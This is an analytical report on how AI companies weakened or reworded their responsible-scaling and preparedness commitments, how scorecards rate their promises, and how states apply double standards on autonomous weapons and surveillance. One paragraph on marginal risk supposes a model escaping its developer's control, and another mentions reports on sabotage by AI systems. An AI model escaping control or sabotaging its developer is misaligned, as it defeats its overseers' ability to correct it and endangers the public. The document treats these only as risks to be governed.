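The 2023 policy also barred Anthropic from treating a dangerous model as acceptable because other companies' language models were dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could loosen its limits substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

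The second edition, from October 2024, kept the pause but gave Anthropic more ways to avoid it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, allowed the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer to approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures existed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if it couldn't secure the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), delete them. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

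Anthropic abandoned its 2023 rule on competitors in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The company's changelog, which goes back to 2023, includes even corrected typing errors but not this reversal. Its policy page also has marked-up comparisons for several small updates but none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest.

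Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It kept a promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees would add little to the risks that ASL-3 addressed.

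Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Some conditional promises remain. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to delay in two situations, both limited to models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the danger is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain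 the danger, it will delay until it has matched their safeguards. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, although both companies then have the most reason to race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but it does not commit to one.

The definition of automated research therefore matters, and Anthropic has changed it repeatedly. Version 2.2 of its policy had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Regular reports on the risk of sabotage by AI systems now cover part of the same concern.

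By July 2026 a model crossed the remaining threshold only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, so doubled progress is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If progress would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold, they have tripled the year's gain. This doesn't count as doubled progress because the overall pace hasn't risen, and Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace gives no sign of runaway acceleration. That is sensible if runaway acceleration is the danger, but it also means the promises to delay take effect later.

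### What happens if a rival goes first

OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its safeguards depend on competitors. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

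These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which set no minimum. But OpenAI may not need strong safeguards to be more protective than a careless rival. If the rival's filters stop half of dangerous requests, filters that stop 51% are more protective. The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the restraint, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework on the day Google deleted its list of forbidden applications. In the update, the company describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's limits also depend on other developers. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to withhold a high-risk model and to stop developing a critical one, but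 a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's public model already gives attackers the same ability, Meta's model may not qualify. Meta can therefore relax its limit in response to a careless rival without revising or breaching its framework, which makes the limit much weaker than a quick reading suggests.

All these clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a second careless model would help only the same attackers, who could use either one, it adds almost no risk. If the second model has its own independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by escaping its developer's control, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The argument for matching a careless rival is therefore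 much stronger when the risk is misuse by outsiders than when the model itself might act dangerously.

### The changes side by side

| Company and date | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Do not harm yourself or others, for example to "develop or use weapons" | Clarity, and room for work such as cybersecurity | Revision |
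| Google, February 2025 | No technology whose "principal purpose" is to injure people | Oversight, due diligence, and benefits that outweigh risks | AI is now general-purpose, and democracies should lead | Revision |
| Anthropic, between 2023 and May 2025 | Other companies' dangerous models are no excuse | May lower safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them | Its own added risk would be small | Revision |
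| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before training at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards improve | Abilities don't arrive in neat groups | Revision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No clause on rivals | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | A rival can raise the risk that everyone faces | Revision |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Insider theft adds little to these risks | Exemption |
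| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Revision |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI compresses "two years" of progress "into a single year" | The phrase means total AI capability, not researchers' productivity | Readers could understand it either way | Reinterpretation |

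Google DeepMind's and Meta's clauses are missing from the table because they qualified a limit without replacing a stricter one.

### Badly specified promises, or forecasts

The companies can reasonably argue that they wrote their first promises before they knew how to test for the dangers. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But according to Anthropic (2026), those tests can't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such studies finish. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is a poor basis for a halt and unlikely to persuade a rival to stop too.

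Some of the early rules were also too rigid to be useful. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve the tests. It also had not designed its tests in one area to establish the required sixfold safety margin. The next version of the rules extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes are defensible, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But Anthropic broke each rule before relaxing it, and outsiders know about the breaches only because the company disclosed them.

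The argument that a promise can do harm if only one developer keeps it is harder to assess. Anthropic writes that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". A single company may also be unable to provide some safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the promise openly when it could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to comply easily.

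By its own account, Anthropic already knew some of this when it wrote the original policy. It recognised that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. But the pledge to pause did not depend on government help, so an ordinary reader would have expected Anthropic to pause if governments failed to act.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, although people easily got the impression that it was binding itself. His description fits the 2025 footnote but is a poor fit for the 2023 text, which ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse and allowed substantial loosening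 only in an extreme emergency.

Outside readers disagree about how strict Anthropic's original pledge was. GovAI, a research centre, describes it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, credited the policy with encouraging similar ones elsewhere but called its presentation misleading because it did not strictly require a pause. The 2023 text supports GovAI's reading in that training had to stop if a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready. But it also allowed Anthropic to decide that the test had been too cautious, write another, update the policy and resume training, which supports the critic's reading.

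The wider objection is that if a company can rewrite a promise at will, the promise is only a forecast. Readers can then treat "We will pause" as useful evidence of what Anthropic expected to do in 2023, but they cannot rely on it. The amendment rules largely support this objection. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, and no rival, customer or government has a vote. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect. Version 3.4 allows publication on the same day, so the company could loosen a rule and act on the change that day. A notice period of several months would make the promise harder to abandon under pressure.

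A promise that a company can revise can still change what the company does, so calling it a forecast goes slightly too far. Anthropic reports that having to comply with its own promise pushed it to develop better software for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. Publicly revising a promise also invites criticism that a wrong forecast would not. These pressures probably work best while the promise is not too hard to keep, and nobody outside the company can measure how much they change its behavior.

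### Limits that became stricter

Some edits tightened limits. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for AI research and a requirement that the company treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous abilities in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks.

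In May 2026, Anthropic raised the level of capability that one threshold in its policy requires of a model and lowered the severity of the weapon involved. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at models that could "significantly help" teams develop weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon's effects need only be comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The new threshold could cover more models or fewer, depending on which condition is harder to meet.

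Most of Anthropic's recent tightening concerns disclosure and oversight. The company must now publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose where it has removed material from the public version. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The July update loosened one requirement, and complete reports now have to reach only 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, which the 2023 policy did not allow, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

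## Studies that score AI companies against their promises

Several research groups have tried to measure whether AI companies keep their promises. They turn the promises into checklists and score each company against them. Most of their evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so the scores depend heavily on what each company chooses to disclose.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

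- test their models by attacking them, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House set up no way to monitor whether they did.

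*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for an indicator if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what the indicator describes. News reports, leaks and outside analyses don't count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the scoring involved a lot of judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which came from the vague wording of the commitments.

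One indicator concerns the promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", which would catch employees trying to steal model weights. A company gets the point if it has published evidence of such a programme for its models or AI services.

| Company | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme |
| Amazon | No | It published nothing specific to its Nova models |
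| OpenAI | No | The researchers found no evidence |
| Salesforce | No | It sells insider-threat detection but doesn't say that it protects its own AI systems this way |
| Palantir | Yes | It gets the point by default because it doesn't seem to develop frontier models |

Some of the companies that scored zero may be complying. The entry for OpenAI cites a 2024 article about the company hiring someone to investigate its own employees, which suggests it was doing some work of this kind. Companies also have a good reason to say little about their defences against theft. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. The point also doesn't measure how good a programme is. Anthropic would probably have kept the point when it narrowed its standard on insider theft in May 2025.

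OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The average is 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper. For weight security, both abstracts give an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but the detailed tables give 23%, with ten at zero. The gap in weight security comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets all three points by default in the tables. Giving it zero lowers the average from 22.9% to 16.7%, and probably explains most of the difference in the overall average too.

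Default points raise other scores as well. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but a company that makes no audio or image models gets all four points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%. Half of Palantir's 14 points are for promises that didn't apply to it.

Some other points were easy to earn. Every company reported what its models can do, which also advertises them. Every company also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all 16 belonged to the same government-run consortium. A company could also score despite conduct that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

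A company can also score low without having broken a promise. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, so on a strict reading, a signatory without such a model had promised very little.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The first group had only two more months to act, so time can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. However, one of them, the start-up Inflection, scored only 37%, level with the lowest scorers in the second group. The other six early signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten non-members. Membership itself earned each company two points, which accounts for about 7 of the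 33 percentage points between members and non-members. The rest may reflect better conduct, but large developers also publish far more documents where researchers can find evidence.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

A promise to publish something is much easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

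Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and eight of them had not published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM and Samsung Electronics, which also signed but aren't among the twelve companies that published.

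Two in five signatories therefore broke a promise that they could have kept by publishing a few vague pages. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were still competing, so they lacked even the partial excuse of a company that had stopped building frontier models. Any American framework published since January 2026 is weaker evidence of a voluntary promise kept, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

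All three Chinese signatories were among the eight. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Some of the others may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek signed a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release. It has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing the results, so it would score the same on a checklist of public documents as a company that had run no tests.

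### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each framework got one of seven scores, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. For example, the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on outside review because it promises yearly external audits. Anthropic scored 75% because its roughly yearly reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying it might involve outside experts.

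Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which gave G42 an advantage because the framework was shaped by the scorers' own ideas of good practice. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience in managing risk. But a framework that combined the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise far more than they do.

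Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

Vague wording lowers a company's score in this study, but it would improve its record in a study that counted breaches. For example, Anthropic missed a testing deadline in 2024, which it could not have done if it had promised only "regular" tests. The company with the best framework could therefore also have the most known breaches.

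Companies whose models aren't yet dangerous can also make ambitious promises without having to do much to carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. For example, Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on board oversight, the same as OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller developers may have better practices to offer, or may face less pressure to do what they write. The scores can't show which explanation is right because they are based only on what companies promise. xAI, for instance, got credit for promising to share its evaluation results, although it had released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report.

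### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do as well as what they promise. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition of the index, published in July 2026, has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Seven experts graded nine companies using public data and information from the companies themselves, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

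Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which concerns threats such as losing control of an AI more capable than people, no company scored above a D+ and six of the nine got an F. The index also gave two companies an F for their safety frameworks.

The letter grades make some differences between companies look larger than they are and others look smaller. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28. On the usual American scale, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so each company missed the next grade by a few hundredths of a point. A slight change in the weights could have raised both grades. eWeek also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

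Not answering the institute's survey probably lowered some companies' scores here too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer it, and three of the four failed overall. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. This is a reasonable objection to any indicator based on the assumption that a developer can monitor its users, but it doesn't explain why, by the end of 2025, Mistral still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

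Rankings also depend on the choice of criteria and weights. Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the index, but Meta narrowly beats it in the SaferAI study, by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the wording of frameworks, and Meta's is more explicit about how a catastrophe might happen, while the other two scorecards also count things like safety research. Changing the weights can alter the ranking even when the data stay the same. In the White House study, Google beats Microsoft when each of the 30 indicators counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 73.5% to 72% when each of the eight commitments does. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. The top two places are more informative, because OpenAI and Anthropic take them in all three studies despite the different methods.

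### The same company over time

The AI Safety Index comes closest to following the same companies for several years. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or worse, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. By December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of C+, according to an article on Magzter. In July 2026, Anthropic kept its C+ and OpenAI fell to a C.

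Between the last two of these editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, yet its overall grade stayed the same. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the overall grade combines 37 indicators, so it can stay the same when a company abandons one of its most important promises, especially if the company improves on others.

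The index has also changed. It grew from six companies to nine, and an earlier edition had 33 indicators. Changes in rank are even harder to interpret than changes in grade, because a company's rank also depends on what the other companies do. Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest edition while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall alone would have moved Meta up one place.

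SaferAI's ratings have a similar problem. Its first round, in 2024, covered all the documents that companies had published, and the second covered only their frameworks. However, the second round compared successive frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind using the same criteria. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. The final version, published in August, has no commitment to outside tests and says only that xAI "may notify" law enforcement, so xAI's scores on outside review and on escalating problems fell. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

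This comparison follows a company over time, but it measures the text of a promise, not the company's conduct. The scores also go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic's score of 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The White House study covers only the conduct that companies disclosed, up to a single date. It has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. King and Lenox could answer that question about the chemical industry's code because they had mandatory emissions reports from both members and non-members. The studies of AI companies have no comparable data and rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

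## States and AI companies that condemned a use and kept it for themselves

The scoring studies compare a company's conduct with its own promises, but detecting a double standard requires comparing what an actor does with how it reacts when someone else does the same. Five AI cases allow this comparison. The last column of the table gives the result of the actor-neutral test.

| Actor | What it condemned or wanted to ban | What it kept for itself | The difference it claims | Would it accept the same from a rival? |
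|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Using weapons that nobody can stop or control | Drone swarms that find and attack targets | Its weapons stay under human control | Probably, because the ban is so narrow |
| United States | Chinese AI surveillance | Freedom from contract limits on surveillance at home | American law already prevents abuse | Not if legality is enough; perhaps if independent courts can intervene |
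| Meta | Chinese military researchers' use of its Llama models | Llama for American defence agencies | Meta authorised them, and democracies should lead | Only under a condition that Meta never wrote down |
| Anthropic | Hacking with Claude by a group linked to the Chinese state | Terms that let the US military use Claude for offensive cyber operations | Democracies may use AI to defend themselves | In principle, but outsiders can't check the condition |
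| OpenAI and Anthropic | Chinese rivals training on their models' outputs | Training on other people's text without permission | Training on text creates something new, while copying a model creates a substitute | Only in part |

### China's narrow ban on autonomous weapons

On 13 April 2018 China told a United Nations expert group that it wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should cover only their use. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. China's position could be sincere, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 also banned the use of poison gas without stopping states from making it. But such a treaty would let China build and test the weapons, and would restrain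 it only when it most wanted to use them.

China also defined the weapons very narrowly. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- it carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill
- no human intervenes at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of the conditions and the target
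- it learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected

The paper suggests a treaty against weapons that have all five characteristics. Other weapons may be highly autonomous if they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time. The ban wouldn't cover a swarm that finds and attacks radar vehicles without human approval but has an off switch, because the swarm lacks at least the third and fourth characteristics. Researcher Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the definition leaves out many of the weapons China is developing.

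The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Georgetown University researchers found Chinese military procurement documents for swarms that can identify, track and jointly attack targets on their own. Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes how engineers at a military-linked university trained defending drones to pick out the most vulnerable attackers, as hawks do with prey. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed every attacker in 5.3 seconds. Liang's (2026) *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* reports that CETC, a Chinese defence electronics group, counts autonomous learning and evolution among an effective swarm's core capabilities. This ability seems to match the fifth characteristic on China's list for unacceptable weapons, but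 a swarm that had it would still be acceptable unless it also had the other four.

The charge of a double standard therefore mostly fails. China's proposal would let every other country build the same swarms, and China has not promised to give them up. A better objection is that the ban would restrict almost nothing. An army has little use for a weapon that it can't stop and that may attack its own troops, and Kania notes that Chinese commanders especially value central control. By the standard that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, the ban would be very shallow, because it would require states to change very little of what they would do anyway.

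The narrow definition is also convenient for China's diplomats. Kania quotes a 2011 Chinese military dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A ban using the dictionary's definition would cover the swarms. If China condemned an American swarm that had an off switch, the charge of hypocrisy would be justified, because China would be applying the dictionary's definition to its rival and the diplomats' narrower one to itself.

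### Votes at the United Nations and the talks of 2026

China has been just as careful about the timing of a treaty. It supports negotiating a binding one "when the conditions are mature", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), and wants states to agree first on what they are regulating. It abstained in the General Assembly disarmament committee's votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute Ifri calls this a calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Asking for a definition first is reasonable, because states can't enforce a ban on something they haven't defined. But China's own definition is so narrow that most supporters of a treaty are unlikely to accept it,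 so China's conditions may never be met.

The resolutions passed by similar margins every year. The committee vote was 164 to 5 in 2023, according to United Nations records, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives 161 to 3 for 2024. The full Assembly voted 164 to 6 in December 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the committee voted 163 to 5 in October 2026. Russia opposed the resolutions of 2023, 2025 and 2026. The United States neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, but it voted against those of 2025 and 2026. The texts had become more demanding, from mainly asking for a report in 2023 to calling for negotiations in 2026, so the American votes alone don't prove a change of mind.

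In 2025 the United States voted against a general resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which it had supported the year before. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes its objection that the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. The committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

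Neither the American nor the Russian government has an obvious double standard on a treaty against autonomous weapons. Both argue that existing law is enough, and both oppose new binding rules for any country, which would leave their rivals as free as they are. Their policy is consistent, even if one considers it reckless.

The United States was less consistent about what a text should contain. In September 2026 the expert group finished a draft framework, and Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, relaying The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian pressure weakened several of its safeguards. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentions the weapons' design and development, or whether their behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Reliability and traceability were two of the five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted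 for its own AI in 2020. Whichever country asked for those deletions, the United States was pressing for a weaker text on a subject where it had already set itself a standard. This is the reverse of the usual double standard. A government may accept a rule that it can rewrite but refuse the same rule as an international obligation.

The draft went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva that November. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). After talking through the night, delegates agreed only that experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts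 will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise, even though Washington hesitated to accept a binding treaty. China supported a new protocol or was at least open to one, but this carried little risk because Russia was likely to block the proposal in that forum anyway. China's abstention in New York three weeks earlier, in a vote that no single country could block, is probably better evidence of what it wants.

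Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the same report. A month earlier, France had joined a group of fifty countries that called human control over the use of force urgent. A government can sincerely hold both views if it expects a voluntary agreement to come sooner or attract more major powers. A voluntary agreement also lets the government drop it later.

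Supporters of a treaty are not impartial either. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Most of the 130 have no advanced programme to give up, so their support hasn't been tested. Ukraine, which Antena 3 lists among the countries open to a new protocol, would have far more to lose because it depends on drones to fight Russia.

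The United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI, and distrust explains part of their reluctance. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes an analyst who compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, since each fears that the other would sign and cheat. But the same analyst describes the declaration as mostly general principles. A country gives up very little by keeping to general principles while its rival cheats, so fear of cheating is a better reason to refuse a strict treaty than to refuse this declaration.

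Bode et al. (2023) suggest that willing states could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They could then finish a treaty without Russia's consent, but it wouldn't bind Russia.

### Surveillance abroad and at home

In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI company SenseTime and the camera maker Hikvision, citing their part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In late 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, then refused to keep the company's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes those negotiations.

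China's surveillance in Xinjiang helped police detain huge numbers of people, whereas rejecting a contract term doesn't put anyone under surveillance. The Defense Department said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. An official could reject the term because of such a veto, without wanting to spy on anyone.

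The Department's position still depends on the claim that the law is a sufficient limit. Chinese law also permits extensive surveillance, so the difference has to be that the United States has independent courts that can stop abuses.

Courts provide this protection only if the law covers the practice. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such purchases into a detailed record of someone's life. Anthropic told the Department that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. If Anthropic is right, the United States is relying on a safeguard that doesn't yet cover some of this conduct, and the rejected contract term would have covered part of what the law does not.

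Microsoft has enforced a rule against surveillance on a friendly government, but only after outsiders exposed the problem. Its terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, found evidence for parts of the report, and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services in September. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company applied the principle in every country. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli military, and its employees had been protesting for months before it acted. But because the rule was published, critics could hold Microsoft to it, much as Greenhill's concept of "hypocrisy costs" would predict.

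### Meta's exemption for American defence

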